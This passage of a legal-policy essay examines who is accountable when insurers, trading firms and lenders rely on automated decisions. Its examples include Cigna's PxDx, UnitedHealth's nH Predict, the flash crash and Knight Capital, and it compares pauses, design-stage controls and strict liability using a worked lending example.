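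Speed also doesn't show that a refusal was wrong. If someone claims for a chemical peel and has no condition that would justify one, a doctor might correctly refuse in a second. Somebody at Cigna presumably thought about the list of accepted diagnoses, too, since it includes more than 200 codes for vitamin D tests. The human choice has moved from the individual claim to the writing of the list. If Cigna had promised only that doctors would write its rules, it might well have kept that promise while using PxDx.

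Cost also helps explain why the refusals happened. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about the same, so Cigna had often paid for them. Requiring a doctor's review had protected patients partly by making refusals expensive, and batch signing removed that protection. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it was paying every claim for the test without review. It estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 of those claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

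A shorter review can cost less. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, which is affordable for a dispute about a $350 blood test.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, in a federal court in Minnesota, concerns much more expensive care. Many older Americans have Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. After a hospital stay, some need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth relied on an AI program, nH Predict, instead of doctors when they refused to cover this care.

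UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps staff and patients plan future care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who review each patient's clinical information.

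This arrangement is good on paper because only a doctor can refuse care, but a prediction could still influence the result before a doctor sees the case. If coordinators approved care up to the date the tool predicted and referred everyone who needed longer, its predictions would in effect determine which patients risked refusal. Evidence is needed to establish whether anything like this happened.

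Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so a court can examine whether the company did what it promised. As in the Cigna case, the patients are relying largely on what their insurer wrote. An insurer could weaken such claims by promising less in next year's documents, unless a statute also requires a doctor to be involved.

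In March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins issued the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which sets out what UnitedHealth must hand over before trial. The plaintiffs had made extensive requests, and she granted most of those that bear on who made the decisions.

| UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, what its makers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions | Its source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it |
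| Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since 2017, two years before it began using the tool | Policies for types of facility where it does not use the tool |
| Pay, performance and disciplinary records of the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Savings it expected on this care when it bought naviHealth | Its general revenue and profits |
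| Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations of its other AI tools |

UnitedHealth must also name the doctors and coordinators involved in decisions about 300 patients. It had objected that a full list would include thousands of people. A random sample of 300 patients can be quite informative. If records showed that a doctor had opened the medical file in 60% of those cases, the share for all patients would probably be between about 54% and 66%.

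Elkins was right to treat the source code as less important. The plaintiffs need to know who decided, and code that predicts a 16-day stay cannot show whether a doctor later read the file. A staff target under which coordinators were punished for exceeding the prediction would be far better evidence.

Elkins also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to compare the company's practices before and after 2019, but it doesn't prove that software replaced doctors, because doctors applying a stricter policy could also have caused it.

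The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's May 2026 *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Rebuilding a decision from its records

Suppose a teacher in Sacramento has a $400 scan, and her insurer's letter tells her that a doctor found it unnecessary. Her lawyer obtains this part of the system's log:

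| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09.14.03 | Software finds that the diagnosis code does not match the scan |
| 11.30.00 | The doctor opens a batch of 50 claims |
| 11.31.00 | The doctor signs 50 refusals |
| 11.31.02 | Software creates the teacher's letter |

The doctor averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, as in the reported Cigna figures, but this log is much better evidence than a company-wide average because it shows which batch included the teacher's claim and has no entry for anyone opening her medical history. The insurer could still show that the doctor had read the history in another program that morning, so the lawyer should ask for that program's log too. A longer time would not prove that the doctor had considered the claim, because the doctor might have opened the batch and left the desk.

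Override rates help to interpret the time stamps. If the doctor usually approved five or six claims in each batch of 50 that the software had marked for refusal, she was probably reading something. If she approved none of the last 10,000, appeals can help to show whether the software was that accurate. If outside doctors reverse half of the refusals they review, the software plainly made mistakes, although patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

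Staff targets help explain why a doctor worked so quickly. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard with the number of PxDx cases each had handled. Cigna says its directors have no incentive to refuse claims, and counting cases is not the same as paying a bonus for refusals. But doctors who receive such a scorecard know that the company is watching their speed. The scorecard is also unusually trustworthy evidence, because managers made it to run the business, not to persuade a judge.

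No patient could afford to collect all this evidence for a $400 scan, which is why class certification matters so much. The log can also help a court decide whether to certify a class. If doctors signed every batch in the same way, one trial can decide whether they considered anyone's claim. If they read some files and not others, the insurer can argue that each patient's claim must be decided separately. That would end most of the claims, because they are too small to bring alone.

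### When the records are missing

The insurer might reply that it deleted the log, or that its software never kept one. The teacher has the burden of proof, so without some further rule the insurer would benefit from its own failure to keep the log.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that when a patient sues over care that involved AI, existing case law allows English courts to draw an *adverse inference* against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. This means the court may conclude that the missing evidence would probably have counted against that party. Berz also argues that a system's opacity should not improve that party's position in court. The patient still has to prove the case overall. The same reasoning fits an insurer at least as well, since the insurer chooses the software and decides what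 it records.

English courts have reasoned this way about much simpler evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ship's crew member had lost some of his hearing, and his employer had never measured the noise on board. The Court of Appeal held that an employer whose own breach of duty deprives a claimant of evidence risks adverse findings.

American federal courts are less generous. If a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, the judge may tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable only if the party *intended* to deprive the other side of them. The teacher, who cannot prove what the doctor was thinking, would have to prove that whoever deleted the log meant to keep it from her. The rule also does not help her if the software never recorded whether the doctor opened her file. Courts can penalise a party for losing a record much more easily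 than for never making one, so legislators need to specify which records insurers must make.

### Laws that require a doctor to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make the decision by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The older California statute in the Cigna case already reserved refusals for professionals. SB 1120 also describes what they must do, which makes it harder to defend a refusal signed without opening the file. However, it sets no minimum time for the doctor's review and does not require a log of it.

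Other states have chosen different wording. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the *sole* basis for a refusal, so an insurer could argue that even a doctor's one-second glance supplied a second basis. Texas forbids automated systems to make such a decision "wholly or partly", which rules out that argument but gives insurers a reason to describe every tool as mere background information. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. This comes closest to what patients expect, though a doctor who tends to defer to software might comply sincerely and still miss its mistakes.

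State laws also apply to only some plans. Drozd held that ERISA does not override California's requirement of a licensed professional, because the requirement regulates insurance. But states generally cannot impose such rules on plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with workplace health benefits. Medicare Advantage plans are governed by federal law, which separately requires an appropriate health professional to review medical refusals.

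The most useful addition would be to require insurers to log what the software recommended, which parts of the patient's file the doctor opened and when, and whether the doctor changed the result. The European Union's AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Six years would be a more sensible minimum here, because Van Terheyden waited seven months for his outside review and ERISA gives some patients six years to sue for breach of fiduciary duty.

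The patient should be able to see the log without suing. ERISA's regulations already entitle her to free copies of documents that her plan considered or generated in deciding her claim, and regulators could state that these documents include the log. If the insurer cannot produce a log, the law could presume that no doctor considered the claim unless the insurer proves otherwise. Starting in July 2027, California's SB 947 will put a similar burden on employers who use software to dismiss people.

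Insurers already count doctors' cases, so such logs would mainly let patients see what managers can see, though doctors may still object to constant surveillance. A more serious objection is that doctors could learn to open every file and wait 30 seconds before signing. Regulators could make this harder by reading a sample of files and checking whether the doctors' reasons mention anything specific to the patient.

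Insurers could avoid many of these disputes by describing their decisions accurately. They should call care "not medically necessary" only in a letter from a doctor who has read the file. Cigna told another plaintiff, Amanda Bredlow, that the code for her procedure was "missing or invalid". Software can detect that without medical judgement, and a letter asking for the right code needs no doctor's signature. An insurer might abuse this by presenting medical refusals as coding errors, so regulators should check how many patients get paid after correcting the code.

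## Choosing a repair: pauses, earlier decisions, or tests that ignore states of mind

Lawmakers have three main options for fixing these doctrines. They can require a pause, which gives a person time to consider what a machine is about to do. They can impose a duty at the design stage, so that people decide carefully before they switch the machine on. Or they can impose liability without fault, which makes someone pay for the harm regardless of anyone's state of mind. Financial regulators have long experience with pauses and design-stage duties, because trading became too fast for human attention well before lending or insurance did.

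### Five seconds in the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what traders call the flash crash. Much of the selling was in E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 of these contracts in 13 minutes.

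Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, told Congress that the price then fell by 12.75 points in roughly half a second, at about 2.45 pm. This triggered a safeguard that stops trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price down too far. The exchange matched no orders for five seconds, although traders could still enter, change or cancel most orders. Trading restarted at 1056.75, and within three minutes the price had reached 1097.

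Duffy chaired the company that owns the exchange, so he had an interest in praising its safeguard. But according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked well, though it warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. A trader can place an order in five seconds but can hardly work out why prices are falling. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51, so the market recovered without the biggest seller reconsidering.

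The stock exchanges had no equivalent safeguard, and some shares kept falling for minutes. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in certain shares, but orders then went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) blamed inconsistent rules for making the disruption worse. A pause therefore needs to cover every route to the same result. For example, if only banks had to wait a day before refusing a loan, impatient customers might go to lenders that answer at once.

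### Circuit breakers since 2010

Circuit breakers, the rules for stopping trading across the whole stock market, already existed at the time of the 2010 flash crash. They had no effect that day because the market fell by just under 10%, at an hour when only a 20% fall would have stopped trading. The thresholds are now lower. According to FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, a guide from the self-regulatory body for American brokers, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither of these halts applies from 3.25 pm onwards, but a 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

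Individual shares have their own price limits, which for most shares in large companies are 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, every market generally stops trading the share for five minutes.

Trading halted at the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote with advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the halts seemed to calm the market and did no harm. Price swings subsided soon after trading resumed, but they might have done so without the halts, and the exchanges were judging their own rules. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted. This suggests that the selling was more than a brief panic, but it doesn't show that the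 halts failed, because the pandemic was a good reason for shares to lose value.

Researchers disagree about how the trading halts on those four days affected the market. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' trade association, reports that traders held back just before the halts and that prices became more informative afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports larger price swings right after trading reopened, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

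*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reports a "magnet effect" in trading data. As the market approaches a threshold, investors fear that a halt will leave them holding shares they can't sell, so they sell early and make the halt more likely. China seems to have had this problem in January 2016, when it introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold. The breaker stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Chen advises setting wider thresholds in markets that normally move more, and looking for direct signs that trading has stopped working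 properly.

All of these studies measured trading, so they are only indirect evidence that anyone thought more carefully. Traders also have money at stake and news to read during a halt. A benefits official who gets 15 extra minutes for a file may have neither, and her manager may assign her another file to work on in that time.

### Speed bumps and cooling-off periods

Some exchanges slow every order down instead of waiting for a crisis. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends incoming orders through a long coil of cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay lets IEX update its prices before the fastest traders can exploit old ones, so it protects slow programs from fast ones. But it is hundreds of times shorter than a blink, so it would not give a homeowner time to reconsider a paint purchase made by an AI agent.

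Cooling-off periods allow people enough time to think. A Federal Trade Commission rule gives Americans three days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers (Leamy, 2015, *What the 3-Day Cooling-off Rule Is -- And Isn't*). But in a survey reported in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), sellers overwhelmingly said that buyers rarely or never cancelled. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said no buyer had ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right to cancel.

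Jeff Sovern, the law professor who ran the survey, gave a more hopeful explanation in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024). Sellers may offer better deals because they know buyers can back out. He also pointed out that the right costs a seller little more than some paper when nobody cancels.

People seem to use time better before they commit than after. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* notes that buyers rarely cancel building contracts, which take a long time to arrange, because those likely to withdraw do so before signing. Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* describes an online experiment in which 759 Australians faced either a cooling-off period or a requirement to opt in. The researchers concluded that cooling-off periods do not overcome biases such as valuing something more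 once you own it.

If a homeowner's AI agent is about to order 40 tins of paint, asking the homeowner first would therefore probably help more than a right to cancel the next day.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Extra time helps little if people don't know what has gone wrong. On 1 August 2012, staff at the American broker Knight Capital had three times as long as a circuit-breaker halt to stop a faulty program, but the firm still lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC (2013), the trouble began when Knight moved some code in 2005 in the program that sent its orders to exchanges. The change broke an old function that Knight no longer used but had left in place. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and some customers' orders then set off the broken function.

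The function could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the program sent over 4 million orders while processing 212 from customers. On average, it sent about 1,500 orders and lost about $170,000 every second. The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

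Before the market opened, another Knight system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the program and identified an error. The firm had not designed them as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* adds that Knight kept sending orders while technicians looked for the fault. Its risk-monitoring tool could not stop orders when the firm exceeded its own limits.

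The SEC charged Knight under rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule took effect in 2011 and requires brokers with access to exchanges to maintain controls reasonably designed to manage the risks, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The controls must deal with mistaken and duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits, according to Mondaq. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

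The SEC did not have to prove that anyone at Knight had considered the 4 million orders or known they were wrong. Knight broke the rule by preparing inadequately. This makes the rule far easier to enforce against firms that use fast software than one that requires knowledge or intent.

But the rule had been in force for about a year and did not prevent the disaster. Knight had reviewed its controls, mostly by listing them and checking that each worked as intended, but had not seriously considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. A duty at the design stage can become a formality, as can human review.

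### A market access rule for AI agents

The SEC's list of what Knight lacked is a good starting point for a rule on AI agents.

| What Knight lacked | What a rule for AI agents could require |
|---|---|
| A comparison of orders sent with orders received | A separate program that blocks actions nobody asked for |
| An automatic stop when the firm exceeded its overall limits | Limits on total spending or refusals, enforced outside the AI model |
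| Adequate testing of new code | Tests of every new version, then a trial on a small share of cases |
| Adequate instructions for staff in an emergency | Alarms that reach someone on duty who can switch the agent off |
| A review of what might malfunction | A yearly attempt to make the agent fail, with results certified by the chief executive |

Firms would also have to keep logs like those proposed for health insurers, so that a regulator could check whether the controls had worked.

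Copying the financial rule exactly would miss much of the harm. Knight lost its own money, which gave it a strong reason to be careful. A lender that wrongly refuses a customer loses only the profit on one loan, and an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim saves money. A limit on the firm's own losses would stop neither. A rule for AI agents would need limits based on signs of harm to other people, such as a sudden rise in refusals, complaints or successful appeals.

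Early decisions also cannot reflect facts that arise later, such as the bridge closure in Lyon, and designers cannot consent to an operation for a patient they have never met. Controls at the design stage are best at preventing a mistake from being repeated thousands of times.

### Paying without asking what anyone knew

Under *strict liability*, a person or company pays for harm it causes even if it took every precaution. American courts already apply this rule to products with manufacturing defects. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause might be the code, the training data or several parts of the system interacting. Strict liability wouldn't require the injured driver to prove that anyone was careless, which she may never be able to do.

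A milder rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), lets a court presume carelessness if that kind of accident normally happens only when someone was careless. Dickinson points to lawsuits over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, which a court let go ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software fault. The rule works less well for loan refusals, because even a careful lender will sometimes refuse the wrong person.

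Dickinson also describes law professor Mihailis Diamantis's proposal that courts treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and software doing the same task. Suppose people make 20% of the decisions and cause harm in 6% of them, while software makes the rest and causes harm in 2%. The average is 2.8%, so a system that causes harm in 2.5% of cases would pass, and one at 3% would fail even though people cause harm twice as often. Courts wouldn't need to examine how the system works, but someone harmed by a system that passes would get nothing.

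Insurance can pay even when nobody was at fault. Dickinson argues that in such cases people's own insurance is usually a more efficient remedy than a lawsuit. That is plausible for car crashes and medical bills, which many people already insure against, but few could buy insurance against wrongly losing a disability benefit. Lawmakers could instead require the company that uses the software to insure itself. Insurers that charged careless companies more, or refused to cover those without proper controls, would help regulate them. If every company paid the same premium, insured companies would have much less reason to be careful.

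A compensation fund goes further by paying victims itself instead of making whoever caused the harm pay. New Zealand has covered accidental injuries regardless of fault since 1974, and in return people there generally cannot sue for compensatory damages. A fund for AI harms could collect a small levy on each automated decision. It would suit cases where several companies contributed to a system and nobody can tell whose part failed.

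Compensation is inadequate where the law mainly aims to assign blame. If Michael Coscia could have avoided prosecution for his decoy orders by repaying other traders, he might have treated the repayments as a business expense. Under the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose for AI agents, liability still depends on whether somebody took reasonable care. Strict liability removes that test, so a company that tested its software for a year would owe as much for the same injury as one that never tested it.

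A compensation fund can miss a violation of consent. Suppose a surgeon never tells the man with prostate cancer that monitoring is an option, and the operation goes perfectly. The patient has lost a choice about his own body, but he has no injury for the fund to compensate. Likewise, paying drivers who hit unlit trailers would not answer the sheriff's comment. Lawmakers should therefore keep the rules on consent, reasons and serious crime, and add liability without fault to them.

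### Dickinson's case for leaving it to the courts

Dickinson would prefer legislators to do much less. People have often feared new technology and then passed badly designed laws about it. After passenger lifts appeared in the nineteenth century, many American states barred anyone under 18 from operating one that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Meanwhile, courts dealt with lift accidents through the ordinary duty to take reasonable care.

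Courts have adapted old rules to machines before. When a telephone directory printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear", a Georgia court held that the publisher could be liable for libel. Dickinson thinks the same principles can deal with a chatbot that makes false statements about someone.

Dickinson gives several reasons to distrust new statutes. Legislators cannot collect all the local knowledge they would need to write good detailed rules. Large technology companies have the money and motive to shape those rules in their favour. Outdated rules are also hard to repeal. He accepts that some AI accidents will leave a victim unable to prove fault, but argues that courts already have several ways to respond, including strict liability and doing nothing.

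Dickinson's argument is strong against detailed technical rules but weaker against general duties. A statute that specified how an AI agent must store its instructions would probably be out of date within a year. The market access rule, however, requires reasonable controls without prescribing a particular kind of software, so brokers have been able to change their systems without a change to the rule. Dickinson also counts early laws on lift ropes and brakes as too detailed, but he gives little evidence that they did harm, and passengers in 1890 could hardly test the brakes themselves.

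The main reply to Dickinson is that courts usually act after the harm, and only if someone sues. Robodebt had collected money from hundreds of thousands of people before the government abandoned the scheme. The trial over Cigna's rapid refusals is not due until late 2027, more than five years after many of them. Many people with good cases never appear in court. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of Americans sued for debt lose because they don't respond, although many of those lawsuits have no merit. Cases like these end without a judge examining the arguments, so they do nothing to develop the law.

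Courts seem well suited to car crashes, where the injury is obvious and the claim is large enough to pay a lawyer. Legislators are better suited to small losses spread over 100,000 people. They could answer part of Dickinson's objection by writing general duties and making each statute expire after five years unless they renew it.

### A lender with 10,000 applications a day

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a day for one-year loans of $5,000. Its AI agents decide each one within seconds and refuse 3,000. Under the lender's own rules, 150 of those refusals are wrong. Those applicants borrow elsewhere at an interest rate eight percentage points higher, which costs them $400 each, or $60,000 in total. Staff cost $40 an hour. These figures are invented, and a legislator should replace them with a real lender's.

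The table compares four rules, with these further assumptions:

- **Review every refusal.** Staff spend ten minutes on each file and catch 70% of the mistakes.
- **Review disputed refusals.** The lender holds each refusal for two days. In that time 300 people object, including 30 of the 150 with good cases. Staff spend 20 minutes on each objection and correct all 30.
- **Controls before launch.** Four full-time employees test and monitor the agents, and others check 120 random refusals a day. This reduces the mistakes to 90.
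- **Strict liability.** The lender must pay $400 for each wrongful refusal. Only 60 people claim, 15 of them correctly, and each claim takes half an hour.

| Rule | Staff hours a day | Delay before a final refusal | Wrong refusals left | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every refusal | 500 | One day | 45 | Applicants, $18,000 |
| Review disputed refusals | 100 | Two days | 120 | Applicants, $48,000 |
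| Controls before launch | 52 | None | 90 | Applicants, $36,000 |
| Strict liability | 30 | None | 150 | Lender, $6,000; applicants, $54,000 |

Reviewing every refusal requires about 63 full-time staff, each limited to 48 files a day so that every file gets its ten minutes. The review costs the lender $20,000 and saves applicants $42,000. The savings exceed the cost, but the lender has no financial reason to pay for the review because the savings go to the applicants. Strict liability is supposed to give the lender a reason, but it fails because most applicants never find out that the refusal was wrong.

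A regulator could solve this by charging the lender for the estimated number of mistakes in all its refusals. Over 20 working days, the random checks would cover 2,400 refusals. If 120 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 4% and 6%. The lender would then pay into a fund $400 for each of the estimated 5% of all its refusals that were wrong. The fund would compensate the people already identified and spend the rest on finding others. The regulator would have to choose which files to check, because the lender might pick the easy ones.

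The rules also produce different results when there is a sudden fault. Suppose a Monday update makes the agents misread some weekly wages as monthly ones, so that they wrongly refuse another 1,000 people a day. If nobody notices until Friday evening, 5,000 people lose a total of $2 million. Reviewers might notice sooner, but they would have 4,000 files a day instead of 3,000, so they would have to fall behind or cut each review to seven and a half minutes.

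A lender with good controls would try the update on 5% of applications first. The fault would raise refusals in that group of 500 from about 150 to about 200. Chance alone would rarely move the number by more than 20, so an automatic stop at 175 refusals would almost certainly catch the fault on the first day. By then, the update would have caused at most about 50 extra wrong refusals and $20,000 in losses. A stop at 155 would repeat China's mistake, because it would halt the system on nearly a third of ordinary days.

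If the agents refuse a woman credit because her former flatmate's debt appears on her record, the automatic stop would not help her, since one mistaken refusal would barely change the overall rate. But American lenders must already give specific reasons for a refusal, so she would know what to dispute.

The best rule for this lender probably combines controls before launch, human review of disputed refusals, and payment for the mistakes that remain. If a fifth of the people with good cases object, as before, the rule would take about 152 staff hours a day and leave 72 wrong refusals, for which the lender would pay $28,800. Having staff review all the other refusals would then cost roughly as much as it saved.

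If the lender's managers discover that the agents are refusing people because of their race and leave the agents running, there should be consequences beyond payment. A lender could afford to pay $400 a person indefinitely, so courts would still need to determine what the managers knew and when.
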